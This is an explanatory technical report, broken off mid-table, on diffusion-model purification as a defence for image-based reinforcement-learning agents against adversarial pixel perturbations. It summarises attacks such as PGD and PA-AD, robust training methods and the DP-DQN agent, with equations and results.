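# Diffusion-model purification as a defence for image-based reinforcement-learning agents, and where it fails

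## Image-based agents, attacks on what they see, and diffusion models

Diffusion-model purification is a defence for reinforcement-learning agents that act on images. Reinforcement-learning agents are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. Many of them, in video games, robotics and driving simulators, get their information from a screen or a camera, and someone who can alter those images can make a well-trained agent fail. The defence first passes each image through a generative model trained on unaltered images, so that the agent acts on a likely clean version of it.

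### Agents that act on images

The agent's task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For agents that act on images, most papers treat the image as the state. In this report, a "frame" is the image the agent receives at one time step.

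Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is the standard small example. The agent moves a paddle up or down, gaining a point when the opponent misses the ball and losing one when the agent misses it. Play stops when one side has scored 21 times, so the agent's total for a game lies between −21 and 21. One image does not show which way the ball is moving, so policies for Atari games usually receive several recent images at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the last four, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels.

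A policy $\pi$ is the trained function that maps a frame, or several, to an action. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the discounted sum of rewards $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R_t$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ gives the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_\pi(s',a').$$

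A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every action from the frames it receives, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A well-trained DQN wins Pong by 21 to 0. In Pong, the Q-values of "up" and "down" are far apart when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, because the wrong move loses the point, and nearly equal when the ball is on the far side of the screen.

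### The observation attack

Huang and colleagues were the first to attack such a policy after training, through its input alone. At each step $t$, the attacker replaces the true frame $s_t$ with a perturbed frame $\tilde{s}_t$. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t)$, but the environment still moves on from $s_t$. In Pong, the attack doesn't move the ball and does damage only by making the agent move the paddle the wrong way. In one of their examples, a DQN misses the ball after a change so slight that converting the image back to the usual 256 grey levels removes it.

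Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised this setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They proved that there may be no policy that does best in every state against its own worst attacker. In their three-state toy environment, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing under one, because the attacker shows it the wrong state each time. A random policy still earns something, because its actions don't depend on the state it is shown. The attacker's problem is easier. Once the policy is fixed, finding the worst attack is a Markov decision process in which the agent's losses are the attacker's rewards, so the attacker can use reinforcement learning to search for it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal adversary as the one that minimises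 the policy's expected return from every state.

Papers usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume what they call the worst case, in which the attacker sees every true frame in real time, has a clean copy of the environment, and knows the policy and all the defences around it. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers with no access to the target policy. These attackers trained their own policy on the same game and reused the perturbations that fooled it. Their attacks were weaker but still cut the score significantly in most games.

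Researchers explain only briefly how anyone would get between the environment and the agent. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point to defects in sensors and communication channels. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of a self-driving car: someone tampers with its camera image or GPS signal while the road stays the same. These examples serve as motivation, but the experiments take place in games and simulators, where the researchers edit the frame in software.

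An attacker free to send any image at all could send a black screen, and the problem would be trivial. The usual restriction is a pixel budget $\varepsilon$, the most by which any one pixel may change:

$$\|\tilde{s}_t - s_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Grey levels run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level up or down, and 15/255 allows fifteen, about 6% of the range. Sun and Zheng illustrate the larger budget with a white bar in Pong that has the value 236 and never changes during play. An attack at 15/255 scatters its pixels between 221 and 251. A frame is valid if the environment can produce it under some policy. No sequence of moves in Pong can produce the scattered bar, so the perturbed frame is invalid, which is the kind of flaw that purification exploits.

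Limiting the change to each pixel is one option, and other limits lead to different attacks. When Huang and colleagues instead capped the total change across the image, the best attack on one Pong frame painted a second, false ball below the real one. Realistic false content like this later becomes the main difficulty for purifiers. Most defences, however, have been tested against attacks with a per-pixel limit, and three of those attacks recur in nearly every evaluation.

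Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts near the true frame and uses the network's gradient to find how each pixel should change to make the agent's choice worse. It takes a small step in that direction, reduces any pixel change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats. The standard test of Zhang and colleagues uses ten iterations. Sun and Zheng's formulation minimises $Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$, the value in the true frame $s$ of the action the agent chooses when shown the perturbed frame $\tilde{s}$.

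MinBest, an attack from Huang and colleagues, lowers the probability that the agent takes the action it would have taken on the true frame. Their version uses a single calculation to shift every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. It accounts only for the current time step and does not distinguish harmless wrong actions from disastrous ones.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), an attack with two components. The director uses reinforcement learning to learn which wrong action to provoke at each step to minimise the agent's total reward. The actor then computes a frame within the budget that provokes that action. The director chooses among a handful of actions rather than all possible images, which keeps the learning manageable for games.

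The gap between the last two can be large. In the 2021 tests by Sun and colleagues, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.0002, a Pong DQN scored 21 under random noise, −10 under MinBest and −21 under PA-AD. That budget is about a twentieth of one grey level. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase the change, so an attacker could not make it in an ordinary 8-bit camera image and would have to add it after the software had converted the pixels to decimals. The result is stronger evidence that an unprotected network is fragile than that the attack is a practical threat.

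### Training smoother policies

Before purification, the main line of defence was to train the policy so that small changes to the frame would not change its action. Zhang and colleagues supplied the reason to expect this to work. They proved that the value a policy loses to its worst attacker is at most a constant times the largest difference between its action probabilities on a frame and on any permitted perturbation of that frame. Their SA-DQN adds a penalty to ordinary DQN training. Let $a^*$ be the best action on a training frame $s$, and let $B(s)$ be all the frames within the budget. The penalty for that frame is

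$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*),\; -c\Big\},$$

which is positive whenever some permitted frame makes another action look better than $a^*$. The small constant $c$ stops the penalty from rewarding ever wider margins. Nobody can try every frame in $B(s)$, so training either searches for a bad one with PGD or computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs. At a budget of 1/255, PGD took a plain DQN from 21 to −21 in Pong, while SA-DQN stayed at 21.

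Consistent actions are not the whole of robustness, however. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, picture an agent that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. In clear weather the short bridge is better; in fog, when one misjudged step is fatal, the wide one may be. WocaR-DQN, the method of Liang and colleagues, brings this sort of foresight into training. It learns a second value function $\underline{Q}$ that assumes an attack at every future step:

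$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big],$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that some permitted perturbation of $s'$ could provoke. The agent learns to prefer actions that score well on both the ordinary and the worst-case values. WocaR-DQN also concentrates the smoothness penalty on frames where a mistake is expensive, weighting each by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-value. In Pong, the frame that Liang and colleagues show with a high weight has the ball close to the agent's paddle.

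Both methods work well at small budgets and collapse at large ones. Sun and Zheng measured the following average Pong scores over ten games:

| Policy | No attack | PGD 3/255 | PGD 15/255 | MinBest 3/255 | MinBest 15/255 | PA-AD 3/255 | PA-AD 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −19 | −21 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −20.8 | 21 | −21 | 18.7 | −20 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | −21 | 21 | −21 | 19.7 | −21 |

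The exact figures depend on the trained agent and on how well the attack is implemented. For a plain DQN under MinBest at 3/255, for instance, Liang and colleagues report −9.7, while Sun and Zheng report −21. Such differences are far too small to explain the collapse between 3/255 and 15/255.

Sun and Zheng give two reasons for it. First, the guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs probably become loose when the set of permitted frames is large, so the network is trained against attacks that could never happen. Second, the penalty requires the same action to be best across the whole set, which a Q-network may be unable to learn. A practical problem is that the budget must be known before training, since a policy trained for 1/255 gives no protection against a larger budget.

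In their results for Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, WocaR-DQN scored higher under PA-AD at 15/255 (21.6) than at 3/255 (12.3). The agent was always moving forward, whatever was on the screen, which earns about 21 points, compared with 34 for an unattacked DQN. Smoothness can lead to this behaviour because a policy that ignores its input is perfectly smooth. False frames can't mislead such a policy, but it doesn't respond to the cars either.

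A different approach alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. This can produce more robust policies, but it roughly doubles the experience needed for training and takes a great deal of computation when the input is an image. Purification relies less on the policy being robust and instead tries to repair the frame, which requires a model of what unaltered frames look like.

### Diffusion models

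A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to undo noise. The most relevant version here is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel. It has a forward process that needs no training and a reverse process that a neural network learns.

The forward process takes a clean image $x_0$ and corrupts it over $K$ small steps. Step $i$ shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise, the amount of which follows a schedule $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$ fixed in advance:

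$$x_i = \sqrt{1-\beta_i}\; x_{i-1} + \sqrt{\beta_i}\; \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \mathbf{I}).$$

Independent Gaussian noises add up to a single Gaussian, so there is no need to go through the steps one at a time. With $\bar{\alpha}_i = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_i)$, any noise level is one calculation away from the clean image:

$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}\; \epsilon.$$

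When $\bar{\alpha}_i = 0.99$, the image keeps 99.5% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. When $\bar{\alpha}_i = 0.01$, the image keeps only 10% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.995. By step $K$, the result is almost pure noise.

The reverse process goes back one step at a time. A network receives the noisy image $x_i$ and the index $i$ and returns $\epsilon_\theta$, its estimate of the noise in that image. The model subtracts a portion of that estimate, rescales, and adds back a little fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. In other words, it draws $x_{i-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean

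$$\mu_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{1-\beta_i}} \;-\; \frac{\beta_i\, \epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_i)(1-\bar{\alpha}_i)}}.$$

To generate a new image, the model starts from random noise and repeats this from $i = K$ down to 1. The survey *Diffusion Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes each step as following a gradient towards images that are more likely and less noisy. "Likely" means likely under the distribution of the training images. A model trained on frames from unattacked play therefore estimates the clean distribution, which is the probability distribution of unaltered frames.

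Training is simple by comparison. The procedure takes a clean image, picks $i$ at random, draws noise $\epsilon$, mixes the two with the one-line formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its guess:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \text{average of } \|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon\|^2 \text{ over images } x_0, \text{ noise levels } i \text{ and noise draws } \epsilon.$$

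The loss is called "simple" because Ho, Jain and Abbeel drop the weights that the full derivation, from a bound on the likelihood of the data, gives to each noise level. Without those weights, almost clean images count for less in training, and heavily corrupted ones, which are harder to denoise, count for more.

It may seem strange that a network trained to recognise noise should know anything about images. But an estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture. Rearranging the one-line formula gives $\hat{x}_0 = (x_i - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}$, and from that

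$$\|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\|^2 = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}{\bar{\alpha}_i}\; \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2.$$

At any given noise level, a better noise estimate means a better reconstruction, and vice versa. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) explains this equivalence. The factor in front is about 0.01 when $\bar{\alpha}_i = 0.99$ and 99 when $\bar{\alpha}_i = 0.01$, so the same error in the noise estimate does little harm to the reconstruction of a lightly noised image but ruins that of a heavily noised one.

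Reinforcement learning and diffusion modelling both use the term "time step", and many diffusion papers write theirs as $t$, but the two kinds of step are unrelated. In this report, $t$ counts the game's frames and actions, while $i$ counts noise levels within the processing of one frame. If a purifier takes ten denoising steps on a Pong frame, $i$ falls from 10 to 0 while $t$ stays the same, and the ball moves only after the agent has acted.

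## How a diffusion model cleans a single frame

Purification with diffusion models began in image classification. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which puts a pretrained diffusion model in front of an existing classifier and retrains neither. Because the diffusion model is trained only on clean images, DiffPure assumes nothing about the attack or the classifier, and a policy can replace the classifier without any change to the procedure. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was higher than that of the best defences of 2022, although Lee and Kim (2023) later found those scores too high in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

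### Adding noise and taking it away

Let $x_a$ be the attacked image. DiffPure first runs the forward process on it, up to a chosen noise level $k$ well short of the full $K$:

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_k}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_k}\; \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \mathbf{I}).$$

It then runs the reverse process from level $k$ down to 0 and passes the result, $\hat{x}$, to the classifier. Generating a new image uses the same reverse steps and differs only in starting from pure noise, so it can end anywhere in the clean distribution. Purification starts from a noisy copy of the received image, whose large features are still visible and guide the result.

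Nie and colleagues write the reverse process in continuous form, with a noise time $\tau$ that runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise):

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(\tau)\,\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,\tau)\big]\,d\tau + \sqrt{\beta(\tau)}\;d\bar{w}.$$

Here $\tau$ decreases, so $d\tau$ is negative. The term in $x$ reverses the shrinking that the forward process applies to the image. The score $s_\theta$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood of noisy images, and following it moves the image towards more likely ones. The last term adds a little fresh noise. The score is a rescaled noise estimate, $s_\theta = -\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}}$, so an ordinary DDPM network can supply it.

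The one setting that matters is how far to run the noising process, $\tau^* = k/K$. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual value is around 0.1, or 100 reverse steps. With the standard noise schedule, this scales the image to about 95% of its original strength and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 42 grey levels relative to the scaled image. The attack in the same experiment changes each pixel by at most 8 grey levels.

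The method needs this noise to destroy information before the model can fill in a clean version. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) point out in *Purify++* that the reverse process has a deterministic version, and that running it forwards and then backwards returns exactly the input image, including the attack.

### What the noise erases

Nie and colleagues support the first step with a theorem. Let $p_\tau$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $\tau$, and $q_\tau$ that of attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when samples are easy to tell apart. Under the forward process,

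$$\frac{d}{d\tau} D_{KL}(p_\tau\,\|\,q_\tau) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta(\tau)\, D_F(p_\tau\,\|\,q_\tau) \;\le\; 0,$$

where $D_F$ is the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. As long as the distributions differ at all, more noise brings them closer.

For example, an attack might move a pixel's grey value from 0.9 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost exactly a budget of 15/255. After adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence between the clean and attacked pixel distributions is $0.06^2/2\sigma^2$, which is 0.045 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.0018 at $\sigma = 1$. Both values are so small that a single noisy reading of the pixel gives almost no evidence of whether the attack took place.

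But the theorem holds for any two distributions, including two kinds of clean image. If 0.9 means that the ball is there and 0.2 means that it isn't, the divergence falls from about 6.1 at $\sigma = 0.2$ to only 0.245 at $\sigma = 1$. The noise therefore erases the ball as it does the attack, but at a higher noise level. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee a purified image of the same class as the original. In its example, the clean data form two clusters, centred on 1 and −1. A sample from the first cluster receives too much noise, and the reverse process carries it to the second, which the paper calls purification error. DiffPure therefore depends on the attack's changes being small compared with the differences that matter for the decision, so that some noise level can hide the changes without hiding those differences.

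A second theorem of Nie and colleagues deals with the cost of noise. If the score never exceeds a fixed size, then with high probability

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|x_a - x\| + \sigma\, C_1 + \gamma\, C_2,$$

where $x$ is the original clean image, $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\bar{\alpha})/\bar{\alpha}}$ is the noise relative to the image, and $\gamma$ is half the accumulated noise rate $\beta$. $C_1$ depends mainly on the number of pixels and $C_2$ on the size of the score. Both noise terms grow with $\tau^*$, which is the argument for keeping it small. As a guarantee the bound is weak. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\tau^* = 0.1$ the second term alone is about 13, while an 8/255 attack moves the image by at most 1.7. The attack's own size also stays in the bound at full strength, so the theorem doesn't prove that purification brings the image any nearer to the original.

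The experiments show this trade-off. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $\tau^*$ rose, for example from 91.0% at 0.075 to 89.0% at 0.1. Accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell, peaking between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the attack. The best $\tau^*$ was highest for an attack that shifts pixels slightly sideways instead of changing their brightness. How soon clean accuracy falls also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. On portrait photographs, raising $\tau^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by about two points for a smile classifier (89.8% to 87.6%) but barely changed it for a glasses classifier (93.9% to 93.8%), presumably because a smile is the subtler feature.

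Using one noise level for all images is a compromise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the best level differs from image to image and that cleaner images need less noise. Their method sets the level from the length of the score vector, which indicates how unusual the image is under the model. Nguyen and colleagues instead use much more noise than DiffPure and correct the result during the reverse process to keep its distance from the received image between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum limits changes to the content, and the minimum prevents the result from returning to the attacked image.

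### One pixel with two possible clean values

What does a denoiser do with a value that no clean image contains? Suppose that in clean frames a certain pixel is always either 0.2 or 0.9, each half of the time, and that the denoiser receives 0.84. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the noisy value be the clean value plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, without the shrinking. (Dividing $x_i$ by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}$ turns the DDPM formula into this one.)

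By Bayes' rule, each clean value $v$ gets a weight equal to its prior probability times the chance that noise would carry it to 0.84. The priors are equal here and cancel, leaving

$$w(v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(0.84 - v)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

At $\sigma = 0.2$, the weights are

$$w(0.2) = e^{-0.4096/0.08} = e^{-5.12} \approx 0.0060, \qquad w(0.9) = e^{-0.0036/0.08} = e^{-0.045} \approx 0.9560,$$

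and the average clean value is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.0060 + 0.9 \times 0.9560}{0.0060 + 0.9560} \approx 0.896.$$

The attack is almost gone. At $\sigma = 1$, the same received value leads to a very different answer:

$$w(0.2) = e^{-0.2048} \approx 0.8148, \qquad w(0.9) = e^{-0.0018} \approx 0.9982,$$

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8148 + 0.9 \times 0.9982}{0.8148 + 0.9982} \approx 0.585.$$

If the noise is that strong, 0.84 is only weak evidence that the clean value was 0.9 rather than 0.2, so the average falls between the two, at a grey that never occurs in a clean frame.

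A perfectly trained denoiser returns an average of this kind in a single step, because the average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. The full reverse process takes many small steps and adds fresh noise along the way. If the model is good, the process ends on one of the clean values, chosen at random in proportion to the weights. At $\sigma = 0.2$ it would return 0.9 in 99.4% of runs. At $\sigma = 1$ it would return 0.9 in 55% of runs and 0.2 in the other 45%. In a game, the single-step denoiser might draw two faint balls where the full process draws one sharp ball, possibly in the wrong place.

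The calculation so far holds the noisy value fixed at 0.84. In a complete DiffPure run, 0.84 would be the attacked value, and the purifier would add its own noise before denoising. Sometimes that noise pushes the pixel below the midpoint of 0.55, which makes the noisy value stronger evidence for background than for ball. Averaged over the possible noise draws, a sampling purifier with $\sigma = 0.2$ turns this ball pixel into background about one time in ten. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it does so about once in 400 runs, so the lowest of these settings is the safest.

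It might seem that still less noise would be better again, and for this pixel it would, since the only clean values are 0.2 and 0.9 and the faintest suspicion of noise is enough to rule out 0.84. Photographs are less tidy. Suppose instead that the clean values form a Gaussian around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average given a received 0.84 is then

$$\frac{0.9\,\sigma^2 + 0.84 \times 0.05^2}{\sigma^2 + 0.05^2},$$

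which is 0.842 at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 0.896 at $\sigma = 0.2$. With little noise, the model takes 0.84 for ordinary variation and leaves the attack in. With more noise it removes the attack, but it would do the same to a pixel whose true value was 0.84, so fine shading disappears too.

Real frames have thousands of pixels, and their evidence adds up. If ten pixels were always either all 0.2 or all 0.9, and all ten read 0.84 with noise added, the chance of the right answer at $\sigma = 1$ would rise from 55% to 88%. Large objects can therefore be recovered at noise levels that erase small ones. This is a problem in Pong because the ball is the smallest object on the screen and the one the agent most needs to see.

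### In what sense the purifier "projects"

Papers on purification often describe the diffusion model as projecting an attacked image onto the clean data manifold. The manifold is the set of clean images, pictured as a thin, curved surface inside the space of all possible images. In Pong, for example, an 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixel values, but about four numbers determine everything except the score: two coordinates for the ball and one for each paddle. Projecting an image onto the surface means finding the nearest point on it.

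Removing random noise from a frame is almost the same as moving it to the nearest clean frame, because nearly all of the noise points away from the surface of clean frames. In a space of $n$ dimensions, random noise spreads evenly over all directions, and only a few of them run along a surface of dimension $d$. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, proved that if the noise is small compared with the surface's bends and folds, projecting a noisy image onto the surface lands close to the original. The error is at most around $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the noisy image's distance from the surface, which for Pong is $\sqrt{4/7056}$, or about 2.4%.

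The phrase becomes less accurate when the noise is larger. In the one-pixel example, the nearest clean value to 0.84 is 0.9 at every noise level, yet the averaging denoiser returned 0.585 at $\sigma = 1$. Permenter and Yuan note that, in general, the ideal denoiser returns a weighted mean of clean images, which need not be a clean image itself. They could not rule out a large error when a point lies exactly between two clean images, but the ideal denoiser stayed close to the true projection over 10,000 sampling runs on CIFAR-10. However, those runs began from random noise, and an attacker can search for the points in between.

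Measurements on purified images are harder to reconcile with the idea of projection, which should bring an attacked image closer to the clean original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and measured their distance from the originals before and after purification. The distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64 with the standard procedure, and from 1.15 to 3.08 when they ran only the reverse process, without adding noise. A standard measure of visual similarity also fell, from 0.97 to 0.80 for the standard procedure. Most of this change comes from the purifier's own random draws, which affected the output about 170 times as much as varying the input within the range of the attack.

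Liu and Wei then fixed the random draws, so that the purifier treated every image in exactly the same way, and found what does shrink. Two slightly different versions of an image come out much closer together than they went in, even though both end up some way from the original. The ratio of the distance after purification to the distance before, which they call the compression rate, depends on how many noise levels the purifier goes through:

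| Noise levels | Noise added, then reverse process | Reverse process only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.461 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.248 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 0.195 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 0.177 |

Roughly half of a small random change remains after ten levels, and about a fifth remains after 150. Changes that lead away from the manifold of plausible images shrink strongly, while changes along it, from one plausible image to another, mostly remain.

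"Projection" thus describes the direction in which a purifier moves an image reasonably well, but it doesn't accurately describe where the image ends up. Given its input, a purifier returns a likely clean image or an average of several, and it cannot determine which one was the original.

### Why pixel attacks on games are easy to remove

This procedure suits game frames better than photographs. A pixel in Pong's white bar has only one possible clean value, 236, so the ideal denoiser restores it exactly after a 15/255 attack, at any noise level. Most of a Pong frame is similar, because the background and score area either don't change or take one of a few fixed appearances, which the model learns exactly.

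Contrast protects the parts of the frame that do change. If a pixel can only be 0.2 or 0.9, an attacker would have to move it by 0.35, about 89 grey levels, before the wrong value became more likely. A budget of 15 grey levels is far too small for that. This protection fails when the received value is itself valid, which an attack without a per-pixel limit can achieve. The usual per-pixel attacks produce impossible frames. Sun and Zheng regard this as a fundamental limitation of those attacks and built their defence around it.

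DiffPure as it stands is too slow for an agent that has to purify every frame before it acts. On an NVIDIA V100, a graphics processor for data centres, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds with it at $\tau^* = 0.1$. Nie and colleagues themselves call the method inapplicable to real-time tasks.

Sun and Zheng train a DDPM on frames from 30 games that an ordinary policy plays without interference. To shorten purification, they start the reverse process from the incoming frame $\tilde{s}$ itself, or from $\tilde{s} + \phi$, where $\phi$ is a small amount of Gaussian noise on each pixel. They then run $k$ steps, with $k$ far below $K$. They treat the attack as a small amount of noise already in the frame, so the model can begin near the clean end of the process.

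The version that uses an ordinary DDPM adds no noise before the reverse steps. It takes 10 reverse steps against attacks of 1/255 and 3/255, and 30 against attacks of 15/255. If the model follows the 1,000-level schedule of Ho, Jain and Abbeel, level 10 corresponds to noise of about 6 grey levels and level 30 to about 14. The model would then be set to remove noise at least as large as the small attacks and nearly as large as the big one, compared with the 42 grey levels that DiffPure adds to a photograph. An attack is not Gaussian noise, and DDPM training does not guarantee that the model will treat it as noise. But the reverse steps add some randomness, and in Liu and Wei's measurements the reverse process alone compressed small changes slightly more than the full procedure did.

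Their faster version uses progressive distillation, which repeatedly trains a new sampler to do in one step what the old one did in two. This can reduce the number of steps from 1,024 to eight. Each remaining step replaces many of the original ones, so a single step can be enough. During the agent's training, this purifier adds noise of 5/255 and takes one step. Results from image classification suggest that using fewer steps harms purification less than it harms image generation. When Zhang, Luo and Zhang cut the number of steps on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 25, the usual measure of error in generated images rose from 4.2 to 22.4, while accuracy under attack fell only from 89.3% to 88.0%. They suggest that starting from a slightly noisy image leaves less room for error than starting from pure noise.

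Sun and Zheng say their defence does not depend on the attacker's budget. This is true of the policy, which they train once, at 1/255, and use against every attack, but less so of the purifier in their tests. The ordinary version takes three times as many steps against the largest budget, and for Pong they chose the fast version's settings separately for each attack, with added noise ranging from 1/255 to 10/255. A defender would not know which attack to expect, but could always run the ordinary version for 30 steps, because Sun and Zheng found in Freeway that extra steps took more time without lowering the score.

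To test the purifier by itself, they measured the distance between true Pong frames and their perturbed versions at all three budgets. Purifying both frames reduced this distance. Like Liu and Wei's compression rate, this comparison doesn't show how far either purified frame is from the true one. That matters less for the agent here than for an ordinary one, because it learns from purified frames and has to cope with the purifier's distortions from the start.

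## Acting on several purified frames: the DP-DQN agent, its results and its running cost

A purifier may return a different likely clean frame each time it runs with fresh noise. DP-DQN (diffusion-assisted pessimistic deep Q-network) therefore purifies each received frame four times. It rates each action by its lowest value across the four results and takes the action with the highest rating. Sun and Zheng published DP-DQN in March 2024. *Robust Q-Learning against State Perturbations*, an earlier workshop version, already paired a pessimistic policy with purification.

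### Choosing by the worst case

The reasoning behind DP-DQN starts from a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds with full knowledge of it. Here the agent commits first. Let $\omega_\pi$ be the attacker's best response to the policy $\pi$, and let $V_{\pi \circ \omega_\pi}(s)$ be the return to expect from state $s$ under that attack. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ would satisfy

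$$V_{\pi^* \circ \omega_{\pi^*}}(s) \ge V_{\pi \circ \omega_\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi.$$

Zhang and colleagues had proved that such a policy may not exist, so Sun and Zheng look for an approximation. They begin with environments small enough for a program to list every state. The attacker can change a frame by at most $\varepsilon$, so the true frame must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the received frame $\tilde{s}$. The agent considers every frame $\bar{s}$ in that range and takes the action

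$$\pi(\tilde{s}) = \arg\max_{a} \; \min_{\bar{s} \in B_\varepsilon(\tilde{s})} Q(\bar{s}, a).$$

The inner minimum is an action's worst-case value over the frames considered, and the outer maximum picks the action with the highest worst-case value. If the Q-values are right, the chosen action is worth at least that much in the true frame, because the true frame is among those considered.

This caution has a price. The worst frame the agent considers can lie up to $2\varepsilon$ from the true one, since the attacker moves the frame by $\varepsilon$ and the agent then allows for another $\varepsilon$ in the same direction. From this, Sun and Zheng derive a limit on how far the agent's Q-values under attack can end up below those of optimal play without attacks. After many rounds of training, the largest gap for any state and action is at most

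$$2\varepsilon\gamma L \cdot \frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \text{where } L = l_r + \frac{l_p\,|S|\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and the constants $l_r$ and $l_p$ limit how sharply rewards and transition probabilities change between neighbouring states. The bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but it is too loose to be useful for Atari games. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction after $L$ is 19,900, and $|S|$, the number of states, is extremely large for images.

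The Q-values may also never converge, because each update changes the policy and therefore the attack. In a three-state counterexample, two Q-tables that differ by at most 10 can be at least $11\gamma$ apart after one update, which is farther apart than before if $\gamma$ exceeds 10/11.

With images, the agent can't check every permitted frame. At a budget of 15/255, a mid-grey pixel could have had any of 31 true values, and an 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. Nearly all the combinations are invalid frames anyway. DP-DQN therefore replaces the full range with a belief set $M_t$, the set of true frames the agent considers possible, which consists of four purified versions of the received frame:

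$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \; \min_{m \in M_t} Q(m, a).$$

Suppose that in Freeway the chicken can step forward or wait. Three of the four candidates show an empty lane ahead and the fourth shows a car. With invented Q-values, the choice could look like this:

| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 (car) | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8.5 |
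| Wait | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.75 |

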